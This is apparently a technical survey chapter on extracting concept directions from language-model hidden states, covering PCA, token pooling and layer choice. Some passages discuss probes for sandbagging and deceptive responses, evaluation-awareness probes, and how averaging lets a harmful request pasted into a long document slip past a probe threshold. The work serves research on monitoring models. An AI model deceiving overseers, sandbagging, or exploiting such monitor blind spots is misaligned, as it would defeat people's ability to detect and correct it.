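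The LAT variant of Wu and colleagues pairs activations without regard to their labels. The difference between two independent draws from a set of vectors has twice the set's covariance, and doubling a matrix does not change its eigenvectors. Apart from the rescaling to length 1, the variant is therefore equivalent to PCA on all activations. This makes the concept harder to find than with pairs of one positive and one negative text. If the texts in each such pair are unrelated, $S$ equals $2\Sigma_W$, and in the two-number example the shift would have to be longer than 2.74 to be the first principal component of all activations, compared with 1.94 for the positive-negative differences.

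Software can hide these choices. EasySteer, a toolkit by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), runs established extraction methods through a common interface, and scikit-learn's PCA function always centres its input. If the input is pair differences taken in a fixed order, centring subtracts their mean and so removes the shift, without raising an error.

### A few large dimensions

In many models, a few of the numbers in the hidden state vary far more than the others. Suppose a state has 4,096 numbers, where one has a variance of 10,000 and each of the others has a variance of 1 among texts with the same label. The concept shifts one of these low-variance numbers by 3. If the two classes are the same size, that shift adds 3²/4 = 2.25 to the total variance of about 14,097.

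The first component points along the large number and explains 71% of the variance. The concept accounts for only 0.016% of the variance, yet a probe that uses only the concept's number has an AUROC of 0.98. Scaling each vector to length 1, as in the LAT variant of Wu and colleagues, would not change the first component, because most of the scaled vectors would still point mainly along the large number.

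Researchers can instead divide each number by its standard deviation before running PCA. This removes the advantage of the single large number, but it also gives the concept's number the same variance as all the others, so PCA doesn't favor it either. Standardizing helps when a concept moves many numbers together, but a topic or writing style that moves even more of them can still dominate. Before comparing the resulting direction with another, researchers also have to convert it by dividing each weight by the standard deviation of the corresponding number.

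### Naming a component afterwards

Researchers also commonly run PCA first and then interpret the components. For example, the first component of activations from emotional stories might run from grief to joy, so a researcher calls it pleasantness and reports that it explains 40% of the variance. That percentage measures only how spread out the activations are along the component, relative to their total spread. It would be the same if the component instead tracked story length and happy stories happened to be longer.

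A component can also explain a large percentage of the variance because there are few vectors. After centring, 20 vectors vary along at most 19 directions, so 19 components always explain 100% of the variance and average over 5% each, even for pure noise. Components can also match labels by chance. If a researcher compares 20 components with 10 candidate labels, about 10 of the 200 comparisons should pass the usual 5% significance threshold even if no component is related to any label.

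If two components have nearly the same variance, their directions are arbitrary. With variances of 4.0 and 3.9, for example, the cloud of vectors is almost round in the plane of the two components, so a slightly different sample can rotate both axes by a large angle. The plane may be meaningful even if neither axis is. Evidence that a component's name is right has to come from examples that weren't used to choose the component or the name, such as new stories rated by people.

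PCA is useful for exploring many related concepts. For example, a researcher with the average hidden state for each of 50 emotions would have to choose which emotions to contrast before using a supervised method. PCA on the 50 averages can suggest which contrasts are largest, and the researcher can then test them with labelled examples.

### How well PCA does against methods with labels

Wu and colleagues generated texts for 500 concepts and tested detection in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of them positive, and about 72 test texts. Some negative test texts were deliberately difficult because they used a related word in a different sense. The steering scores range from 0 to 2 and combine another language model's ratings of how much the output contains the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

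| Method | Mean AUROC, detection | Mean score, steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, no hidden states | 0.914 | not tested |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on positive states | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Word counts beat LAT by 0.20, so the PCA methods missed information that is visible on the surface of the text. The comparison does favour supervised methods in one respect. A different language model (GPT-4o-mini) wrote the positive training texts, while Gemma itself wrote the negative ones. A method with labels can learn to recognize the writer along with the concept, but PCA on the positive texts alone cannot. (The difficult negatives, also by GPT-4o-mini, limit how far this trick pays off in the test.)

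PCA fitted only to positive states uses no information about how the classes differ. It can still find a concept whose strength varies within positive texts, since a response about a bridge also contains many tokens that have little to do with bridges. That may be why it beat chance. Wu and colleagues report that fitting PCA to all the states instead made no significant difference. The low scores are evidence against PCA on pooled activations, but they are little evidence about PCA on matched pairs with random signs, which the benchmark did not include.

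Im and Li tested steering on Llama-7B-Chat at layer 13, with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth-seeking. Their theorem says that for any distribution of pairs with finite averages, the mean difference minimizes the expected squared distance between a positive state and the negative state plus a steering vector $v$. The reason is short:

$$E\|d_i-v\|^2=\mathrm{tr}(S)+\|\delta-v\|^2$$

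The first term (the total noise variance) does not depend on $v$, and the second is zero when $v=\delta$. The mean difference is therefore the constant shift from negative to positive states that minimizes squared error. This does not show that the shift changes the model's answers or that its direction is a good probe.

In the experiments, the mean difference did change the answers most. These are averages over the seven behaviours of the percentage of answers showing the target behaviour:

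| Method | Vector added (higher is better) | Vector subtracted (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 74.9 | 18.3 |
| Trained classifier | 56.9 | 28.0 |
| PCA on differences | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| PCA on all states | 53.1 | 44.6 |

For refusal, adding the PCA-on-differences vector and subtracting it both gave 64%, so the vector's sign made no difference to the average. Part of the gap between PCA and the mean difference may come from vector length. The PCA vectors had length 1, while the mean difference kept its natural length, and Im and Li tried the same multipliers, from 0.5 to 3, for all methods. If the natural shift at layer 13 is much longer than 3, no PCA vector could have matched it, even with a perfect direction. Im and Li's plot of the states for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) gives separate evidence about direction. Positive and negative states separated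 clearly along the mean difference but hardly at all along the PCA directions.

Beaglehole and colleagues avoid the centring problem, at least as they describe PCA, because they use random signs. When they compared steering methods on translation between human languages, PCA was rated about the same as the others, but it produced no valid translations from Python to JavaScript. Either noise that outweighs the shift or vectors with the wrong sign would explain this failure. They steer many layers at once, each with its own vector, and a vector with the wrong sign pushes the output away from JavaScript.

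Their detection results are also mixed. On questions from HaluEval, a dataset of correct and invented answers, LAT was 77.3% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 92.8% for logistic regression on the best single layer. When they applied the same directions to general hallucinations in other kinds of text, LAT was 80.1% accurate and logistic regression 71.0%. A direction that depends less on the labels may transfer better. But the logistic probe's F1 score there was only 0.24, and a badly placed threshold could cause that even with a good direction. F1 is low when a classifier misses most positives or raises many false alarms. On toxic messages to the same model, LAT's F1 score was 0.16 and logistic regression's was 0.61.

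### Shrinking the space before training a probe

PCA can also serve as a preprocessing step for a method that uses labels. A researcher keeps the first 64 components, replaces each hidden state with its 64 coordinates, and trains a probe on those. With 400 examples in 64 dimensions, a linear rule can reproduce only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings, so perfect training accuracy becomes informative again. The within-class covariance also becomes invertible, which the Fisher discriminant requires.

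The drawback is that PCA selects components by variance, so it can discard the information that best separates the classes. In the earlier example, which had a high-variance number and a low-variance one that separated the classes far better, keeping only the first component gives an AUROC of 0.53 instead of 0.98.

Regularizing the discriminant leaves a relatively large weight on low-variance axes, while reducing the space with PCA first gives every axis beyond the 64th a weight of zero. Finding out which works better for a given concept requires comparing their held-out scores.

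Separate PCAs also make directions hard to compare. Suppose a researcher fits one 64-dimensional PCA to a set of tweets and another to a set of debate transcripts, then trains a probe for the same concept in each. The first coordinate means something different in the two spaces, so the cosine between the two lists of 64 weights is meaningless. Multiplying each list by its own matrix of components $V$ gives directions in the original space:

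$$w_1=V_1u_1,\qquad w_2=V_2u_2$$

The cosine between the tweet probe's direction and the debate probe's direction is meaningful, but fitting a separate PCA to each dataset may limit how high it can be. For two unrelated 64-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the largest cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is about 0.25. A low cosine may therefore mean that tweets and debates vary in different ways, even if the model represents the concept identically in both. Fitting one PCA to training texts from both datasets removes this limit. Comparing how the two probes rank the same new texts also helps.

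### Removing unwanted variance

For its fourth purpose, PCA is supposed to find something other than the concept. The researcher fits it to neutral texts, which vary in topic and style but not in the concept, and removes the first $k$ components from the hidden states or from a concept direction:

$$h'=(I-V_kV_k^\top)\,h$$

In the correlated two-number example from the comparison of estimators, the first principal component of the noise is the diagonal (1, 1). Removing it from the mean difference, (1, 0), leaves (0.5, −0.5) and raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.87. The Fisher discriminant, which corrects for the covariance by inverting a matrix, reaches 0.88.

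The new direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with the mean difference, so it filters out noise better but describes less accurately how the concept shifts the state. The distortion is larger when the concept itself lies partly along a noisy axis. For example, if the shift is (1, 2) and neutral texts vary mostly along (0, 1), projecting out that axis removes 80% of the shift's squared length. Researchers can report this percentage and compare AUROC with and without the projection on selection data.

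Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, compare methods that treat nuisance variation differently. They start from a question such as "What is the official language of France?" and collect paraphrases, which change the wording, and variants that change the meaning. Let $S_{\mathrm{para}}$ and $S_{\mathrm{change}}$ be the matrices of the resulting movements in the hidden state. Plain PCA uses all the texts together. Contrastive PCA finds the main directions of $S_{\mathrm{change}}-\alpha S_{\mathrm{para}}$, which subtracts paraphrase variation. Their own method solves

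$$S_{\mathrm{change}}\,v=\mu\,(S_{\mathrm{para}}+\epsilon I)\,v$$

and keeps the directions with the largest $\mu$. These move a lot when the meaning changes and little when only the wording does. The division by nuisance variation resembles the Fisher discriminant, and $\epsilon$ has the role that $\lambda$ has there.

To compare the methods, they take the average states for two different subjects and measure what share of the squared distance between them lies outside the directions that each method keeps. They call this share nuisance energy, and lower is better. In a comparison on LLaMA, it came to:

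| Layer | Plain PCA | Contrastive PCA | Dasgupta and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.032 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.068 | 0.0050 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.069 | 0.0085 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 0.059 | 0.0053 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0.0047 |

The largest drop is from plain PCA to contrastive PCA, which uses extra information about which variants are paraphrases. The table is therefore mainly evidence that it helps to know which variation to ignore. Only the smaller gap between contrastive PCA and the paper's own method reflects the choice of formula.

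The exact figures for plain PCA are less certain. LLaMA's values at layers 8 and 12 are 0.89 and 0.96 in one comparison, but 0.52 and 0.59 in another that covers five model families and uses a single pair of subjects. Dasgupta and colleagues say the higher values come from an expanded dataset, yet the values for layers 1 and 4 are the same in both comparisons to four decimal places. On a further set of sentences with ambiguous or slightly altered wording, plain PCA scored between 0.09 and 0.28.

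The advantage is also smaller on a practical task. Dasgupta and colleagues used the retained directions to identify which language model a set of hidden states came from. For unmodified models, their method was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 89.3% for contrastive PCA and 86.1% for plain PCA.

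## How does averaging over tokens change what is measured?

The mean difference, logistic regression and PCA all need one vector per text, but a text of 100 tokens has 100 hidden states at each layer. The pooling rule matters because a concept seldom affects all these states equally.

### The common rules

Let $h_1,\dots,h_T$ be the hidden states of a text's $T$ tokens, and let $s_t=w^\top h_t$ be the probe score of token $t$. The table applies five rules to an invented text whose four tokens have scores 0.2, 2.0, 0.4 and 0.6.

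| Rule | Score of the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_T$ | 0.6 |
| Final $k$ tokens | average of the last $k$ scores | 0.5 for $k=2$ |
| Mean | average of all scores | 0.8 |
| Maximum | largest score | 2.0 |
| Attention-weighted | $\sum_t a_t s_t$, with $a_t=e^{q^\top h_t}/\sum_u e^{q^\top h_u}$ | 1.5 |

In attention-weighted pooling, $q$ is a second trained vector, called the query. The softmax formula for $a_t$ gives every token a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the example, $q^\top h_t$ is 2 for the second token and 0 for the others, so the second token gets 71% of the weight.

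Because the model reads from left to right, only the last token's state can depend on the whole text, but it may not summarize it. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token, and information about a concept reaches the last position only if the attention blocks move it there. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a method for finding the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. On one benchmark with Qwen3.5-9B, the basic version of the method found the right step in 39% of cases when it averaged the states of each step's tokens, and in 29% when it used the state of each step's last token. The paper's explanation is that the last token mostly reflects what comes next. The gap varied, and on another benchmark both approaches scored 21%.

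### Pooling states and pooling scores

For a fixed linear probe, it makes no difference whether a researcher averages the states or the scores:

$$w^\top\Big(\frac1T\sum_t h_t\Big)=\frac1T\sum_t w^\top h_t$$

One practical advantage of averaging scores is that the token scores can also be drawn as a heat map of the text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this.

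The equality fails if a nonlinear step comes before the averaging. Suppose two tokens have logistic scores of 0 and 6. Their average is 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. Converting each score to a probability first gives 0.50 and 0.998, which average 0.75.

The order of pooling and scoring also matters for the maximum. With $w$ = (0.6, 0.8), tokens at (2, 0) and (0, 2) score 1.2 and 1.6, so the maximum score is 1.6. Some researchers instead take the maximum of each coordinate across tokens before scoring. This gives (2, 2), a state that neither token had, with a score of 2.8. The pooled state depends on the axes of the space, which usually have no special meaning in the residual stream.

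Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this kind of maximum on a version of GPT-4o. Taking the maximum made probes on raw hidden states worse, but it generally helped when they first passed the states through a sparse autoencoder. This is a separately trained network that represents each state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The axes then have a meaning, and the maximum shows whether a feature was active anywhere in the text. For sentiment, however, using the features at the last token worked better.

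*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found a similar reversal in hallucination detection. Taking the maximum of raw states gave a lower AUROC than taking the mean in nine of twelve settings. When a small network transformed each token's state before pooling, the maximum gave a higher AUROC than the mean in all twelve. For LLaMA-3.3-70B on trivia questions, pooling after the transformation instead of before it raised the maximum's AUROC from 0.880 to 0.937, while the mean's barely changed (0.913 and 0.911).

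Taking the maximum of raw states can still work well. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling rules for detecting environmental, social and governance topics. The maximum was best for the social and governance tasks, and the last token was best for the environmental task.

Averaging over tokens before estimating a concept direction also changes the direction itself. Suppose a concept shifts the activation at the last of 100 tokens by (1, 0) and at each of the other 99 by (0, 0.1). The mean difference at the last token is (1, 0), but the mean difference of the averaged activations is (0.01, 0.099), which is 84 degrees away. Averaging also changes the within-class covariance that the Fisher discriminant corrects for, because it cancels much of the noise that differs from token to token but little of the variation in topic or style.

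A researcher can also skip pooling during training and treat every token as a separate example with its text's label. A 500-token text then counts ten times as much as a 50-token text. Many tokens get a misleading label because they come before the part of the text that expresses the concept.

### When averaging dilutes the signal

Suppose a concept raises the scores of $m$ of a text's $T$ tokens by $\delta$. Each token's score also contains noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent of the noise in every other token. A probe that reads one informative token has a class gap of $\delta$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, so its $d'$ is $\delta/\sigma$. Averaging all $T$ tokens reduces the gap to $m\delta/T$, because the other $T-m$ tokens add nothing to it. It also reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt T$, because independent errors partly cancel:

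$$d'_{\text{mean}}=\frac{m\delta/T}{\sigma/\sqrt T}=\frac{m}{\sqrt T}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

The mean therefore gives a higher $d'$ than a single informative token only if the number of informative tokens, $m$, exceeds $\sqrt T$. For 100 tokens, $m$ must exceed 10. Compared with using a single informative token, averaging halves $d'$ if five of the 100 tokens are informative and quadruples it if 40 are. The table gives the AUROCs for Gaussian noise and also includes results for the maximum of the token scores.

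| Informative tokens out of 100 | Shift $\delta/\sigma$ | One informative token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.998 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Taking the maximum token score works better than taking the mean when the signal is strong but rare. When five of 100 tokens carry a weak signal, the maximum does worse than the mean, because the highest noisy score usually comes from one of the 95 uninformative tokens. Last-token pooling matches the AUROC for one informative token only if the last token is informative. Otherwise its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

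Dilution gets worse as texts get longer. If a harmful request of 20 informative tokens is the whole prompt, averaging multiplies the $d'$ of a single token by 4.5. If a user pastes the same request into a document of 2,000 tokens, averaging multiplies it by 0.45, and the class gap falls to 1% of its size in the short prompt. A threshold set on short prompts would then miss nearly every such request. This may partly explain why Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

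Token noise is rarely independent, though. A topic or writing style can raise the scores of all the tokens in a text together. If the noise in any two tokens has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean is $\sigma^2(1+(T-1)\rho)/T$, and the condition becomes

$$m>\sqrt{T\,(1+(T-1)\rho)}$$

For 100 tokens, a correlation of $\rho$ = 0.1 between tokens raises the number of informative tokens above which the mean outperforms a single informative token from 10 to 33, and $\rho$ = 0.2 raises it to 46. With 40 informative tokens, the mean's AUROC drops from 0.998 without correlation to 0.80 at $\rho$ = 0.1 and 0.73 at $\rho$ = 0.2, which is below that of a single informative token. In long texts, the mean outperforms a single informative token only if the informative share of tokens exceeds about $\sqrt\rho$, so additional length no longer helps.

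### Large first tokens and text length

In many models, a few tokens have hidden states that are far larger than the rest. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), one or two early blocks create these "massive activations" by writing extreme values into a few of the state's dimensions. Later layers carry the values along, and blocks near the end cancel them. In Llama 2 7B they last from the second layer to the second-last, so they are present in nearly every layer that a researcher might probe. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that massive activations occur mainly at the first token or at delimiters such as punctuation marks. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports values of up to about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

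These states contain almost nothing about the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that, after a certain layer, the first token's state points in almost the same direction whatever the input. In the average, however, this constant vector carries information about length. If $M$ is the first token's state, then

$$\bar h=\frac{M}{T}+\frac1T\sum_{t=2}^{T}h_t$$

Suppose one number in $M$ is 400. It contributes 20 to the average of a 20-token text and 2 to that of a 200-token text. Between texts of 90 and 100 tokens, the contributions differ by 0.44. For comparison, the within-class variance that Sadeghi and Becker measured in LLaMA-3.1-8B corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.1 per number. If true statements in a dataset tend to be shorter than false ones, a probe on averaged states can therefore separate them by length alone. Length can also distort PCA when it is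 unrelated to the label, because differences in $1/T$ can make $M$ the direction of greatest variance.

The simplest remedy is to leave the first token out of the average. Plotting the size of the states by position will show whether other tokens, such as full stops, also have unusually large states. Researchers can also scale each state to length 1 before averaging. Tillman and Mossing found that this worked substantially worse than using the last token, but they did not report how it compared with an ordinary mean.

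Maximum pooling tends to give longer texts higher scores, whether or not they contain the concept. The highest of 10 independent, normally distributed noise values averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 averages 2.5. Matching the lengths of positive and negative texts guards against this.

### Which tokens to include

Programs usually process texts in batches and extend the shorter ones with padding tokens. A mean or maximum should cover only the real tokens, as in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026). If a 20-token text has 80 padding tokens with states set to zero, the mean over all 100 positions is one fifth of the correct one. If the padding states are not zero, they add arbitrary numbers to the mean. Either way, a text's score depends on which other texts are in its batch. Last-token pooling can also fail, because the final position holds a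 padding token if the padding comes after the text.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report a similar flaw in their own code. They took their probe's direction from the last real token, but set the strength of their steering vectors using the average size of the states over all positions, including padding. The strength could therefore depend on how much padding the batches contained.

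Many models expect a special start token before every text. Its state is the same for every text because later tokens cannot influence it, so a probe that reads only this token scores at chance. Deleting it from the input can also change how the model behaves, depending on how the model was trained. Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract much of a model's attention regardless of their content. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that removing the start token eliminated the sink in models trained with that token always in first place. Models trained without a start token formed a sink at whatever token came first. Keeping the start token in the input but excluding it from the pooling is therefore safer.

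Chat models surround each message with special tokens that mark who is speaking. The last token of a prompt formatted this way is usually one of these markers and is the same in every prompt, so any information about the text in its activations must have arrived through attention. Heidari and colleagues read activations from this kind of token. Sadeghi and Becker used no template and read them from the last token of the text itself, so "last token" would refer to different things in the two studies even if they used the same model and dataset.

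A researcher can also choose the text that comes before the last token. Tillman and Mossing followed each passage with a question, such as whether it contained violence, and read the state just before the model's answer. This improved their probes, especially when there were few training examples. Such a probe may detect the model's answer to the question, which the model might not have computed from the passage alone.

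In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They measured whether captions of similar images had similar hidden states, using a separate vision model to determine which images were similar. Averaging 128 tokens of the model's response gave a better match than any single response token, but averaging the prompt's tokens did no better than the best tokens near its end. The averaged response scored 0.410 and the averaged prompt 0.184, although the prompt already contained the caption. These results suggest that advice about pooling responses may not apply to prompts, though the scores do not measure probe accuracy.

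### How much the rule matters in practice

Sadeghi and Becker compared three rules in an appendix. They pooled only the tokens that could express the concept (the answer for truthfulness, the whole review for sentiment) and left out special tokens. For each rule, they chose the best $\lambda$ on one held-out set and measured AUROC on another. The table gives the AUROC for the last token and the change in AUROC from switching to each of the other rules.

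| Concept | Model | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.957 | −0.016* | −0.051* |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092* |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.013* | −0.101* |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043* |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078* |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054* |

Asterisks mark differences that remained significant after correction for the 18 comparisons. For sentiment, the uncorrected 95% intervals in Qwen and Gemma exclude zero, so the mean may have a small advantage. A review expresses its sentiment throughout, which would explain why averaging does no harm there.

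The losses under maximum pooling are harder to interpret. Sadeghi and Becker estimated a new direction from the averaged states for mean pooling, but for maximum pooling they applied the last-token direction to every token. The concept and the noise may lie along different directions at other tokens. As they point out, the result shows that the last-token direction transfers badly to other tokens. They did not test a direction estimated from all the tokens, which might do better.

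Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 rules on 17 concepts and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Passages for most concepts were between 300 and 500 tokens long, and paired passages differed by at most 25 tokens. The average AUROCs were close together:

| Rule | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best rule (a hierarchical window) | 0.780 |
| Mean | 0.770 |
| Last 16 tokens | 0.766 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
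| Last 4 tokens | 0.760 |
| Maximum | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.502 |

These averages understate the differences on some concepts. On six easy concepts, the leading rules all exceeded 0.90, which left little room for improvement. On concepts of medium difficulty, such as toxicity and politeness, the best rule beat the last-token rule by 0.042 to 0.113.

Five concepts, including hedging and causation, add little to the comparison. Agarwal describes all five results as near chance, but four averaged between 0.39 and 0.41, too far below 0.5 to be sampling noise. This may be because each negative text was a light rewrite of a positive one. If cross-validation splits a pair between the training and test data, the probe trains on a near-copy of the test passage with the opposite label and tends to misclassify the test passage.

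In Agarwal's results, the gap between the best and worst pooling rules is 0.278, larger than the 0.147 gap between the best and worst estimators. Agarwal concludes that the choice of estimator matters about nine times as much as pooling, but this compares the estimator gap with the 0.016 gap between the best pooling rule and the last token, which is a reasonable rule.

### When pooling reverses the result

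Pooling can also decide whether a change to the text helps or hurts a probe. In September 2026, a researcher tested this on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The probes learned to distinguish honest from deceptive responses in 287 role-playing examples, and the researcher then applied them to 912 responses from a sandbagging dataset. In a second condition, a one-sentence template that stated only the chosen answer replaced each of the 912 responses. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

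| Pooling | Original response | Template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the full response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Mean of the final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. An experimenter could have concluded that a uniform format makes the probe more accurate if they pooled only over the full response, or less accurate if they used only the final four tokens. Neither probe worked on the templates, since both AUROCs are below 0.5.

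The author chose the four-token window on another Llama model and fixed the protocol before running this test, so the reversal is unlikely to come from picking a favourable window. But the test covers only one held-out model, and in exploratory work on Gemma-2-9B the template hardly changed the full-response result. Each pooling rule also had its own trained probe, so the difference may come from the direction as well as from the tokens scored. The template removed the response's reasoning along with its format, so the test cannot separate their effects.

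Heidari and colleagues found another reversal when they probed six models for whether a prompt looked like a test or an ordinary conversation. In five of the models, the last-token probe worked best beyond the first few layers. In Nemotron3-49B, it reached an AUROC of about 0.8 in the first few layers but was near chance in later ones. Averaging over the prompt's tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in that model's middle and late layers, so the probe separated the two kinds of prompt but ranked them the wrong way round.

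They suggest that this model may spread the information more widely across the prompt. That would explain why averaging over tokens reveals something that the last token alone doesn't, but it doesn't explain the reversed sign. The test set compared prompts from an honesty benchmark with real user conversations, and the average may reflect some other difference between them. Flipping the probe's sign would raise the AUROC to about 0.7 on this test set, but it wouldn't show what the probe detects. Heidari and colleagues report that the correct sign depends on the benchmark.

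### Learning the weights

Attention probes avoid choosing a rule in advance. EleutherAI, a research organization, tested a version with several heads, each with its own query $q_j$ and its own direction $v_j$:

$$s=\sum_j\sum_t a_{jt}\,v_j^\top h_t,\qquad a_{jt}\propto e^{\,q_j^\top h_t+\beta_j t}$$

The number $\beta_j$ lets a head favour early or late tokens. If $q_j$ and $\beta_j$ are both zero, the head computes the ordinary mean. If $\beta_j$ is very large, the head uses only the last token. Unlike a single set of positive weights, several heads can also remove noise that informative and uninformative tokens share, because one head can score the informative tokens while another subtracts the score of the uninformative ones.

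EleutherAI compared pooling methods on two small Gemma models. Mean pooling generally beat the last token on MOSAIC, a collection of text-classification datasets, but generally did worse than the last token on another collection, Neurons In A Haystack. On MOSAIC, attention probes with eight heads mostly beat the mean, while those with one head gave mixed results. On Neurons In A Haystack, even one head improved on the mean, but eight heads were not clearly better than the last token.

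An attention probe can reproduce last-token pooling exactly, so where it fails to beat last-token pooling, the cause must be training. It has more weights to fit than a simple probe, and nothing guarantees that training finds the best ones. Training also affected the simple probes. Mean-pooled probes did better with the L-BFGS optimizer than with AdamW. Attention probes with eight heads always beat mean-pooled probes when both used AdamW, but only in most cases when the mean-pooled probes used L-BFGS. Part of an apparent advantage for learned pooling can therefore come from a badly trained baseline.

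## Which layer should a probe read, and how much does it matter?

A pooling rule determines which tokens a probe reads, but a 32-layer model has 32 hidden states for each of those tokens. In a recent sweep over three models, almost every layer beyond the first third gave nearly the same AUROC. The choice of layer matters more for steering and for claims about where a model represents a concept.

### What changes with depth

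A common account divides a language model into three stages. Early hidden states mostly identify the token itself, middle ones carry more abstract content such as topic or truth, and late ones prepare the prediction of the next token. The early and late stages follow from the model's architecture. Before the first layer, a token's state is a stored vector that depends only on the token (and, in some models, its position). After the last layer, the model converts the state directly into probabilities for the next token.

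Experiments broadly support probing intermediate layers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) used logistic regression on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages, and intermediate layers outperformed the final one in every Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 model it covered. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found a similar pattern for last-token probes in seven sizes of Qwen2.5. Probes on the first layer performed near chance, the best layer was at 64% to 80% of the model's depth, and the error rose again after it. Their texts come in pairs that differ by only a few words. The first layer probably did poorly because attention first has to carry that difference to the last token.

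Probe accuracy that rises with depth does not always mean that the model is computing the concept. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes to recognize prompts that triggered a divergent type of response in a 70-billion-parameter model. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. But the same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that never produced such responses, apparently because the triggering prompts were more ambiguous than the others. Up to about layer 20, then, probes on the large model detect little more than a probe on the small model can detect from the same prompts.

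The three stages are also a poor guide to individual concepts. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed four diffusion language models, which fill in or revise a whole text instead of writing it from left to right. Probes for sentiment were 81% to 89% accurate at layer 0, presumably because words like "awful" reveal it. In one model, accuracy fell from 81.5% there to 77.8% at layer 4 before recovering. Topic peaked later than sentiment, although a text's vocabulary usually reveals its topic too. Diffusion models may differ from ordinary ones here, but word-level information isn't confined to early layers in ordinary models either. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes a store of information about a word's letters that doesn't depend on the prompt, as well as a late signal that varies with the question.

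### Why the direction changes from layer to layer

Each layer adds the outputs of its two blocks to the hidden state, so the mean difference between two classes also grows by addition:

$$\Delta\mu_\ell=\Delta\mu_{\ell-1}+\Delta\mathrm{Attn}_\ell+\Delta\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

The last two terms are the between-class differences in each block's average output. The direction stays nearly the same only if these additions are short or parallel to the existing difference. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 0, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 2, 0). The new direction, (1, 2, 0), is 63 degrees from the old one, even though the old difference is still present. If a later layer then adds (0, 0, 0.3), the direction turns by only 8 degrees. A trained probe's direction can change even when the mean difference keeps the same direction. Every layer also adds information unrelated to the concept, which changes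 the within-class covariance and can therefore rotate the Fisher discriminant.

A persona vector is the mean difference between a model's hidden states when its instructions induce a trait, such as flattery or malice, and when they suppress it, averaged over the tokens of the response. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) computed these vectors for six traits at every layer of two models and compared them by cosine similarity. The direction changed gradually in the early layers, then sharply when the attention block of one layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B) added its output. It then remained stable through the final layer. Before the sharp change, neighbouring attention and feed-forward blocks added differences that pointed in opposite directions and partly cancelled, while afterwards the differences they added were largely perpendicular.

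These cosines are meaningful because all layers of a model write to the same residual stream and share its axes. A probe from layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B might therefore work at layer 26, but one from layer 12 probably would not. The transition occurs at a relative depth of about 0.71 in Qwen and 0.44 in Llama, so its location in one model does not carry over to another.

### Ten depths in three models

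Sadeghi and Becker chose a relative depth of 0.44 in advance for their main experiments, then repeated the measurements at ten depths from 1/8 to 7/8. At each depth, they took the best of six directions between the Fisher discriminant and the mean difference and measured its AUROC on held-out text. They also steered with the mean difference, scaled to one tenth of the hidden state's length (one hundredth in Gemma).

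For truthfulness, the steering effect is the increase in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds that the next word is positive rather than negative. The table shows eight of the ten depths for three of the six combinations of model and concept.

| Depth | LLaMA truthfulness: AUROC | LLaMA truthfulness: steering | Gemma truthfulness: AUROC | Gemma truthfulness: steering | Qwen sentiment: AUROC | Qwen sentiment: steering |
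|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.821 | 0.014 | 0.880 | 0.040 |
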